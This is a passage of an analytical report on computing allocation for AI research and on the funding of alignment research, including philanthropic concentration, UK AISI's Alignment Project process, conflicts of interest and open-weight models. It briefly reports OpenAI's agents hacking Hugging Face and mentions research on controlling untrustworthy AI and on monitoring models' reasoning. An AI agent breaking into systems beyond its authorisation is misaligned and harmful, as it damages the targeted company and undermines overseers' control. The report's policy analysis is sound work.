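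The evidence for larger models is thinner. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a paper by Google researchers, compares the method with conventional training on models of up to 9 billion parameters. The comparison that took the most computing used about 3 × 10²² operations, a thousandth of the 100-day run in the example. The paper also reports a simulation of 1.2 million chips with constant breakdowns, in which eight groups of chips worked productively 88 percent of the time, against 58 percent for a single group that can carry on with fewer chips. The real experiments used thousands of chips.

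Splitting a run across sites can also waste computing. Epoch AI calculates from earlier DiLoCo experiments that going from one site to eight reduces a model's quality as much as losing a third of the operations. If that trend continued, ten hubs training one model together would get the equivalent of about 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations instead of 3.5 × 10²⁵. The 50 state clusters together would get the equivalent of about 4 × 10²⁴, slightly more than one hub alone. Google's newer results suggest a smaller loss, so these estimates may be pessimistic.

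The technology therefore weakens the argument that a large run needs one building, but ten hubs with ten allocation committees would still all have to agree to give their machines to the same project for the same 100 days. A hub could probably drop out briefly. In Reddy's simulation of four sites, missing 2 percent of the exchanges did little harm, but long outages that made each site miss about a quarter of them raised the model's final error by 16 percent. The model had only 22,000 parameters, so the figures may not carry over to a full-size model.

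Companies avoid the problem of agreement because one management controls all the sites. By mid-2025 they had trained several leading models across multiple data centres, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025). They often do this to get enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* proposes building smaller centres near power plants with spare capacity and running them as a single cluster.

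Volunteers are trying to do the same without a central owner, but the largest active network Epoch AI found at the end of 2025 had less than a quarter of the example machine's speed. Although such projects had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, Epoch AI doubts they will gather enough chips to catch up with the leading companies this decade.

### Age, ownership and security

Chips also lose value faster than grants do. The record for computing capacity in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. If that continues, a data centre that set the record today would have about a thirty-fifth of the record capacity in three years. A government that gave every state a cluster would have to replace them all every few years, or the states would be left with outdated equipment.

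Old chips remain useful for longer than that comparison implies, though. Many academics in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey used older chips, and Google has trained a single model on two generations of chips at once without losing quality. The decline matters most for thousand-chip experiments meant to keep up with industry.

The government also controls a much smaller part of AI than it did of physics in the early 1950s, when the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission together paid for nearly all academic physics research. Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 were equivalent to 15.7 million H100s, so a 10,000-chip machine would be about 1/1,600 of the total. Judging by the EU's estimates for much larger sites, it might cost around €400 million. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on computing and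 infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, which is more than €400 million a week.

In 1950, Congress could reshape American science by deciding how to distribute public money. Dividing public chips fairly today would matter a great deal to a university chemist, but it would barely affect Anthropic or who trains the most powerful models.

Computing also differs from grants in the security it needs. Stolen grant money is missing from the accounts, but somebody who copies a trained model's files may leave the originals in place. A site that trains or stores a powerful model therefore needs guards, controlled entry, a well-defended network and checks on its staff. Much of that cost is the same for a small site as for a large one, so dividing a machine among 50 states would multiply it. Most academic work doesn't need this protection, because it uses small models or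 ones that anybody can download. Security is therefore a reason to concentrate the largest runs, but it has little bearing on where to put the rest.

Concentration also makes oversight easier. Epoch AI notes that governments can track large training runs fairly easily while they run in a few big data centres or on dedicated networks between them. The low operation counts for Claude make such tracking harder. BackslashN worries that proposed international agreements rely on monitoring the largest clusters, when much smaller ones may be enough to train a dangerous model.

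### When computing does the research

A 1940s grant paid for people as well as equipment. Computing used to supply only the equipment, but AI agents now do some of the research. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February.

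The figure comes from ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it deserves some caution. Outsiders have had trouble checking such claims. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence it found most informative. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) disputes METR's estimate that AI caused 80 percent of the recent speed-up. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half, because Anthropic would also have had good reason to give its researchers more computing for experiments.

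Tadepalli's argument uses a simple model in which progress in AI software depends on labour *L* and computing for experiments *C*:

progress ∝ *L*⁰·⁵⁵ × *C*⁰·⁴⁵

If the researchers are all human, ten times as much computing gives about 2.8 times as much progress, because there are no extra people to think of experiments. In the extreme case where agents do all the work and run on the same chips, ten times as much computing supports ten times as many experiments and ten times as much research labor, so progress rises tenfold. Nobody has reached that point, and the model's exponents are a guess. But in any version of the model, unequal allocations of computing produce more unequal research as agents improve, because a committee that turns down a request for computing also denies the applicant research assistants.

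This makes Kilgore's concern about geographic spread more pressing, but it also makes one of EPSCoR's best results harder to repeat. The programme's money helped universities hire more than a thousand scientists, most of whom were still in the same state years later. Agents stop working when the allocation ends, and all that remains is what the people around them have learned.

Running agents is also much easier to divide than training a large model, so ordinary grants would work well for it. Each copy of an agent can work on its own problem without exchanging results with thousands of other chips at every step. When Prime Intellect trained a later model, INTELLECT-2, by reinforcement learning, more than 800 separate machines generated the attempted solutions it learned from. Fifty chips in each state could therefore run a fair number of agents on an open model. The best agents run only on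 their owners' services, however, so a state that wanted those would be better off with money than with chips.

### Should governments own the machines?

Critics of public ownership doubt that a government can keep up with companies that spend billions of dollars a quarter. They argue that a company with paying customers has to fix a late or broken machine quickly, while scientists will wait another six months. Governments also struggle to match industry salaries, and research budgets change too much from year to year to plan a large data centre around them. Britain's cancellation and revival of the Edinburgh supercomputer suggests that the critics are right about budgets.

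The objection about keeping up is less damaging, because a public machine can be useful to people who now share four GPUs even if it can't compete with Anthropic's. American agencies already run large supercomputers through universities and laboratories, so a government can own a machine without hiring all the engineers itself, though those operators still have to compete with industry for engineers.

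Supporters of public ownership worry about depending on private suppliers, who can raise prices, change terms or withdraw a service. Officials who have never run a large AI computing system may also not know whether a contractor's offer is good. Critics reply that a government can buy from several competing suppliers, and that public agencies have their own conflicts of interest and political pressures. Both replies are fair, but the second is also a reason to keep the public and private sectors separate enough for each to check the other.

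Buying a machine is cheaper than renting one if it stays busy. Khandelwal and colleagues found in 2024 that an eight-GPU machine cost less than $200,000 to buy and about $650,000 to rent from Amazon for five years. Even if electricity, space and staff doubled the cost of owning it, buying would still be cheaper. Renting makes more sense for occasional large jobs, or when the user doesn't want to be left with old chips.

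Critics also say that safety research needs the companies' cooperation, because the most advanced models belong to them and a rival public effort would be hugely expensive. Owning chips wouldn't have given METR the evidence that Anthropic redacted. But researchers who pay to use a company's model through its online service usually can't examine the model itself, which limits what they can study. On a public machine, they can examine any model that its developer has published, and could train new ones to study.

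A long contract for a fixed number of computing hours could give a government much of what it wants from owning the computers, if public reviewers rather than the supplier decide who gets the time. Ownership is most valuable when the supplier has an interest in the results, for instance when researchers are looking for faults in its models.

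## Who should decide which alignment research is funded?

Alignment researchers often look for faults in models made by the companies that supply their computing and, in some cases, their money. Governments pay for only a small part of this work. Most funding for researchers outside the companies comes from philanthropy, and one foundation gives more than all other philanthropies combined. Private donors therefore largely settle the old questions of who chooses research, who reviews it and how long the money lasts.

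### Who pays

Britain has two public programmes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million from a coalition of governments, charities and companies. By February 2026 new members had raised the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which gives its programme directors unusual freedom, runs Safeguarded AI, which set out to build AI systems whose safety could be proved mathematically. The programme's budget is £59 million, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026).

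In 2023, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced $10.9 million for research on safe AI, in partnership with Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The NSF has since archived that programme, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*. The nearest thing to a successor is AI Forge, a forum for national-security AI research that the NSF and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced on 1 June 2026. It came with a request for information but no sum of money, as Almeida (2026) noted in *DARPA And NSF Quietly Stood Up A Joint Forum*. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that published a parallel notice, mainly evaluates AI models and works on standards rather than funding university research.

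Coefficient Giving spends far more than any of these agencies. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training new people for the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, about three times the combined multi-year budgets of the Alignment Project and Safeguarded AI.

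AI companies also do alignment research, but there is no reliable public figure for what they spend on it. A small fraction of their budgets would rival philanthropic funding. At Anthropic's recent rate of spending on computing and infrastructure, one percent of a year's total would match what Coefficient gave in 2025.

The companies' grants to outsiders are much smaller. In late 2023 several developers and philanthropies set up the AI Safety Fund with over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. In August 2026 Thinking Machines Lab offered grants of up to $50,000 each in credits for its model-training service, according to its *Announcing Safety Research Grants*.

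### How concentrated is the money?

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, lists eleven philanthropic funders. Its funding figures are best guesses. They include policy work as well as research, and they include some money twice because some funders give to others on the list.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
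| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Lightcone Commons | None | $20 million |
| Four smaller funders | $19 million | At least $10 million |
| Total | $554 million | About $1.8 billion |

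Coefficient supplied about 72 percent of the 2025 total. That share would be 70 percent using Coefficient's own lower figure of $351 million, and 68 percent if the total included the whole Alignment Project, so the method of counting makes little difference. Its share should fall to about 56 percent in 2026, mainly because Longview and the OpenAI Foundation are growing.

Economists turn shares like these into an "effective number" of funders by squaring each share, adding the squares and dividing 1 by the result. Ten equal funders give an effective number of ten. The philanthropies in the table give 1.8 for 2025 and 2.6 for 2026. An alignment researcher outside the companies therefore has about as much choice as if there were two or three equal funders, although the list has eleven names.

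### Shared advice and shared fortunes

Two or three funders can correct each other's mistakes only if they judge independently, and alignment funders share much of their judgment. Luke Muehlhauser, a Coefficient grantmaker who posts as lukeprog (2026), wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that Coefficient also advises dozens of other AI safety funders, some of which have billions to give. Lightcone Commons lets several donors rely on the same evaluators. Its first money came partly from Dustin Moskovitz, who with Cari Tuna also provides most of Coefficient's funding. Their fortune also helped fund the NSF's programme.

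A funder's judgment also depends on whom it employs. Mendel (2025) reports in *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* that in late 2025 Coefficient's technical AI safety team had three grant investigators, including Mendel, for over $140 million a year, or nearly $50 million each. If Coefficient was neglecting a topic, Mendel wrote, the likely reason was that nobody there had time to think about it or could tell good proposals from bad. A colleague replied that without Mendel the team would have made fewer and worse grants in theory and in interpretability, the study of how models work internally. A critic of the foundation said that most of its grantmakers still lacked a good understanding of the hardest technical problems.

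Grants in 2024 fit this worry. Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks* cites an analysis of the $28 million in technical safety grants that Open Philanthropy recorded that year, 68 percent of which went to evaluations and benchmarks. These tests are useful and may have been the best choice at the time. But they don't make a model safer, and a researcher with an idea for doing that had few other large funders to try. The Alignment Project started in 2025 with £15 million, or about $20 million. That was more than Open Philanthropy spent on alignment and oversight in 2024, which Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put at roughly $12 million. A modest public programme can therefore matter a great deal in a neglected part of the field.

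Grantmakers disagree about whether Coefficient's small staff holds the field back. Muehlhauser thinks it does, and wrote that when the foundation hires one person fewer, millions of dollars usually go unspent for another year. The blogger Scott Alexander replied by naming five organisations that he said could each use another $10 million immediately. He also cited the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which hires temporary evaluators who direct millions of dollars after a month or two of work. Muehlhauser answered that some organisations want money from other sources, some would spend extra money less well than others could, and some were waiting in Coefficient's queue.

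Both may be right, but the queue supports Alexander's point. It exists because one foundation wants its own staff to understand each grant in detail. Temporary or part-time evaluators would make more mistakes, but they would not all make the same ones.

Funders could also fail together because of where their money comes from. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. That forecast covers every cause, not just AI safety, and depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public, which Anthropic has since done. According to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, the company had pledged 5 percent of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders had pledged 80 percent of theirs. By comparison, 80,000 Hours'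 *Grantmaking for AI safety* estimates that all philanthropic spending on AI safety up to mid-2026 was less than $5 billion.

Stan warns that independent scrutiny of AI companies is becoming dependent on the value of those companies. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked people in the field how likely the leading companies were to lose most of their value within two years. One relayed an AI model's estimate of 10 percent and thought the true figure was higher. Another wondered whether a crash would matter much, because slower AI progress would make safety money less urgent. That is only partly reassuring, since the models already released would still be in use. Government funding has its own risks, but a fall in Anthropic's share price would not automatically cut it.

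### One public programme from call to award

The Alignment Project shows how a public funder can run a competition in a young field. UK AISI describes the steps in *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, *How to apply* and *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

1. AISI staff chose the topics. They asked how to prevent AI systems from taking dangerous actions even when the systems try to, and how to design systems that do not try. They then split these questions up by academic discipline.
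2. Applications opened on 30 July 2025 and closed six weeks later. Applicants described the problem and their approach in up to 500 words, what they would deliver in another 500, and their budget in 200.
3. AISI assessed over 800 applications from 42 countries for relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team. It shortlisted 101. The timetable allowed one week for this.
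4. Each shortlisted team worked with a "research sponsor" for about four weeks on a full proposal.
5. Expert reviewers and a moderation board judged the proposals. The guidance required the final panel to be independent of the research sponsors, and let each funder in the coalition also score proposals by its own criteria.
6. In February 2026 the government announced awards to 60 projects in eight countries.

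About 7.5 percent of applicants received funding, compared with 27 percent at the NSF in fiscal 2024. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged £450,000 (£27 million across 60 grants). The short first form is a good feature because it took much less time from the 700 teams rejected at that stage than a full application would have.

Teams could apply for funding and cloud credits together, and Boston University's *Andrea Lincoln appointed to expert advisory board* (2025) puts the limit on credits at £5 million. Amazon's cloud business supplied much of the computing. By contrast, researchers awarded time on Britain's public supercomputers have to find separate grants to pay their staff. The coalition also offered to introduce teams to investors if they wanted to turn their work into a business.

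The funded projects were varied. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, in ordinary language. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of incentives to questions about AI systems, including what a system should remember about its users. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution, which might help researchers better predict what kind of model they will get.

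The choice of topics still reflected what UK AISI's staff already knew. *Our priority research areas* covered some fields in much more detail than others, mostly because the team or its collaborators had worked in them. AISI acknowledged this and invited proposals outside the list. The invitation probably helped, but a mathematician who found a page of precise questions in her field had an easier job writing a proposal than a psychologist who found a paragraph.

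### Reviewers who know the applicants

Truman objected in 1947 that a board of people from universities would award grants to universities. This conflict of interest is worse in alignment research, because the field is small and the same people serve as applicants, advisers and funders.

Bengio sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, and his nonprofit won one of its grants. Zico Kolter, another member, is also on the board of OpenAI, which supplied a fifth of the project's funding. A third member, Buck Shlegeris, runs Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy. Coefficient recently awarded Redwood more than $70 million, and OpenAI brought it in to investigate how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Geoffrey Irving, who was AISI's chief scientist when the UK government launched the Alignment Project,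 now leads Resolution, a new alignment organisation with a $160 million grant from Coefficient.

None of this shows that anybody behaved improperly. The advisory board is not the panel that judged the final proposals, and a fund that excluded everyone connected with its advisers would exclude many of the best researchers. *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker* calls conflicts of interest "unavoidable" for a grantmaker who wants to do the most good in effective altruism, the movement that many AI safety donors come from. If they are, they should be disclosed and governed by rules. AISI's guidance for applicants contains no rule about what an adviser should do when a colleague applies.

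AISI separated the people who help applicants from the people who judge them, while Coefficient largely combines the two jobs. Mendel spent most of the working week getting better proposals from researchers, by suggesting topics or urging them to be more ambitious. A typical grant then needs approval from one person besides the investigator. This process is quick and can turn a vague idea into a good project, but an investigator who helped design a project is badly placed to notice that it's a poor one.

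Companies in the coalition have the same conflict of interest as the companies that donate computing to NAIRR, because each funder could score proposals by its own criteria. There is no public evidence that any of them misused this power, but the risk would be smaller if the companies paid into a shared fund and left the scoring to AISI.

### Short grants and early favourites

Researchers disagree about what would prove that a highly capable AI system is aligned, and even about which approaches are worth pursuing. In such a field, a one-year grant with milestones favours people who can predict their results.

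Alignment Project grants last between 6 and 24 months, with a default of one year. AISI pays each month in arrears, after the team has reported on its progress. A team with the average grant would have to cover £37,500 a month before the government reimbursed it. A university can easily do that, but a new nonprofit may not be able to. The guidance allows payment in advance only in exceptional cases. These terms are close to the opposite of Bush's first principle in 1945, which was stable funding over several years.

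In *Dan Braun's Shortform*, Braun (2026) complained that job and funding incentives discourage ambitious research. Shlegeris replied that ambition had not always served the field well. He was glad that some researchers had pursued difficult theory, but he thought interpretability had probably done more harm than good, because it drew talented people away from other work and its ambitious tone made the research worse. Other researchers would strongly disagree, which is a good reason not to base all the grants on either view.

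The studies of Howard Hughes investigators suggest that long, flexible support can bring out riskier work from exceptional scientists. Coefficient has moved in that direction, though it mostly funds whole organisations:

- Resolution got $160 million, the foundation's largest AI safety grant. That is more than four times the whole Alignment Project.
- Redwood got more than $70 million over two years.
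- Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, got $68 million over three years, more than twice what Coefficient had given it in the previous four.

Other funders also contribute. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, raised more than $30 million in 2025 from supporters including Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

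Grants of this size let an organisation hire good people and buy computing without writing an application every year. They also make early favourites hard to displace, because an organisation with $160 million can offer better salaries and more computing than a newcomer, and will then have better results to show when it asks for more money. Muehlhauser wrote that Coefficient had closed one of its open calls for proposals so that staff could concentrate on finding founders for new projects. That may well produce better projects, but people the staff don't know lose one way to seek funding.

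Small grants can start groups that larger funders later support. In August 2023, four grantmakers on Manifund, a platform where individuals make grants with donors' money, gave $143,000 to a new research group called Timaeus. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) reports that the group grew and later merged with Resolution. No committee had to agree that Timaeus was promising, and little money was at risk. But the merger brought a group with separate backers into an organisation that depends mainly on Coefficient, so the field now has one fewer independent judgment about what to try.

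ARIA's experience is a warning about committing large sums too early. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes a plan to give one nonprofit £18 million, nearly a third of the Safeguarded AI budget, to develop machine-learning tools for the programme. ARIA first paid up to five teams to prepare full proposals over three and a half months. In November 2025, shortly before the deadline, it stopped the competition. New commercial models were improving at writing software so quickly that the programme's director expected many of the planned tools to be developed without ARIA's help. According to an interview published by ARIA (2025), the director also thought that ARIA would probably have selected none of the teams.

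A ministry might have made the award anyway because it had already announced it. ARIA's freedom to stop probably saved most of the £18 million for something better. Much of the harm from the change fell on the teams that had spent months on proposals and had no second funder with the same plan. ARIA now directs the programme towards practical uses such as cybersecurity, and the director has handed over leadership, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. A call in May 2026 offered teams £2 million to £3.5 million each. Another call is open all year, with quarterly reviews, but ARIA may fund nobody in a given round.

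The record of both forms of funding suggests combining small, quick grants from many people, to start new lines of work, with long institutional grants for groups that have shown results. This mixture is weakest at the step from the first kind of grant to the second. If the same few people decide which groups move up, the variety among the small grants will not last.

### How far do open models help?

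Researchers who can reach a commercial model only through its online service depend on the company, which can change the model, withdraw it or close their accounts. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers learned in training), anyone with enough hardware can download and run it. Researchers can then record the model's internal activity as it answers, retrain it, remove its safety training to see what remains, and repeat others' experiments on exactly the same model. They need nobody's permission, and no company can stop them from publishing unfavorable results.

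Open-weight models are enough for much alignment research. A new method for detecting deception can be developed on an open model, and a method that fails there is unlikely to be worth trying on a stronger one. Thinking Machines Lab's grants are specifically for work on open-weight models, including how to release them more safely and how alignment fails.

Researchers still need expensive machines to run large open models. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek v3 takes up 671 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 holds 80, so just loading the model takes at least nine of them, more than twice as many as a typical academic in the 2024 survey could use. Researchers can use a smaller model, win time on a public machine or accept credits from a company, though company credits bring back some of the dependence that open weights were supposed to remove.

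Researchers also can't use open models to answer questions about a particular company's unreleased systems. Finding out whether a new model hides its intentions, or how the company trained it, requires studying that model and the company's records. Redwood could not have investigated the Hugging Face breach by downloading a different model. And if the strongest systems behave in ways that weaker ones don't, experiments on open models may miss the problems that matter most. Open weights therefore let much of the field work independently of the companies, but researchers who check on the companies still depend on them.

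### The case for central direction

The best argument for a central body is access to unreleased models. A company has good reason not to give its newest system to 60 research teams in eight countries, any of which might leak it. It can more easily trust one government institute with secure rooms and vetted staff. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, AISI has over 100 technical staff and priority access to leading models. The project's grantees can get cloud computing and credits for commercial models, but the listed benefits do not include access to unreleased ones. A sensible extension would let a few grantees run experiments inside AISI, as visiting scientists do at national laboratories.

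With central access, a public body could also choose the investigators, and could require the company under investigation to cooperate if the law allowed it. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI chose the outside groups that would examine its agents. Those groups may have done an excellent job, but a company that chooses its own examiners will always be suspected of choosing lenient ones.

Gaps between funders are another reason for someone to survey the whole field. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026) seeks founders for "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". Muehlhauser's examples include a credible scorecard for AI companies, better ways to monitor models' written reasoning, and technology for verifying international agreements. No university department would naturally take on the last of these. The NSF's early experience supports the argument, since astronomers had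 to wait for an agency that saw filling gaps as its job. But one funder's list of gaps will be incomplete. Mendel admitted that Coefficient's strategy for technical grants was underdeveloped, so a separate list from AISI would be useful.

Urgency is a weaker argument for central control than it seems. Coefficient took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety, while the Alignment Project took more than five months from its deadline to publicly announce its awards. Manifund, where many people make funding decisions separately, can also make grants in days. Funders are fast when each grant needs few approvals, and dozens of small funders can work this way as easily as one large one. OSRD was fast during the war partly because it was centralized, but also because the armed services had already defined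 the problems it worked on.

The Foresight Institute disagrees with the supporters of central direction. Its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* warns that AI is concentrating computing, talent and decisions in too few hands. In response, the institute offers researchers grants, offices and computing together through a "decentralized network". However, the network has only two hubs, in San Francisco and Berlin, and the institute prefers applicants who will work in one of them.

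The remaining argument is about accountability. Voters can complain to a minister about AISI, and Parliament can question its staff. Coefficient publishes many of its grants and its staff argue with critics in public, which is more than some agencies do, but it answers to its donors and nobody outside can overrule it.

But accountable funders can also be unreliable. In February 2026 the British government promised a second round of the Alignment Project for that summer. AISI later wrote that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. Any researcher who had spent the spring preparing a proposal gained little from the work. Coefficient, which is not accountable to voters, increased its spending over the same months.

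### What the grants have produced

There is little evidence yet about which of these funders chooses best. Most Alignment Project grants have not run their full year. Mendel wrote that Coefficient's technical team had tripled its staff and its grants in a year while getting about as much value from each dollar as before, but this is the team's judgment of its own work. Value is also especially hard to measure in this field because researchers disagree about what progress looks like.

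Individual successes are easier to find. Mendel described a researcher who asked for $10,000 of computing and, after some encouragement, got $1 million to attempt something larger. The result was Theorem, a company that develops ways to prove that software is correct and later raised money from investors at a high valuation. Manifund cites Timaeus as a success. Both examples come from funders that were recruiting staff or raising money, and neither account includes the grants that failed. A startup's valuation or a larger grant shows that other funders were impressed, but it doesn't show that AI is safer.

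Failures get less attention. One commenter on Muehlhauser's post called Open Philanthropy's early grant to OpenAI "fairly terrible" in hindsight and asked the foundation to examine publicly what went wrong. The request was reasonable, even if others may judge the grant more kindly, because other funders can learn from a mistake only if they hear about it.

AISI is in a good position to produce better evidence. It shortlisted 101 teams, funded 60 and rejected the other 41, and it requires a final report from every team it funded. If it followed both groups for a few years and compared the weakest funded teams with the strongest rejected ones, it could estimate how much difference its funding made and whether its reviewers had picked the right projects.
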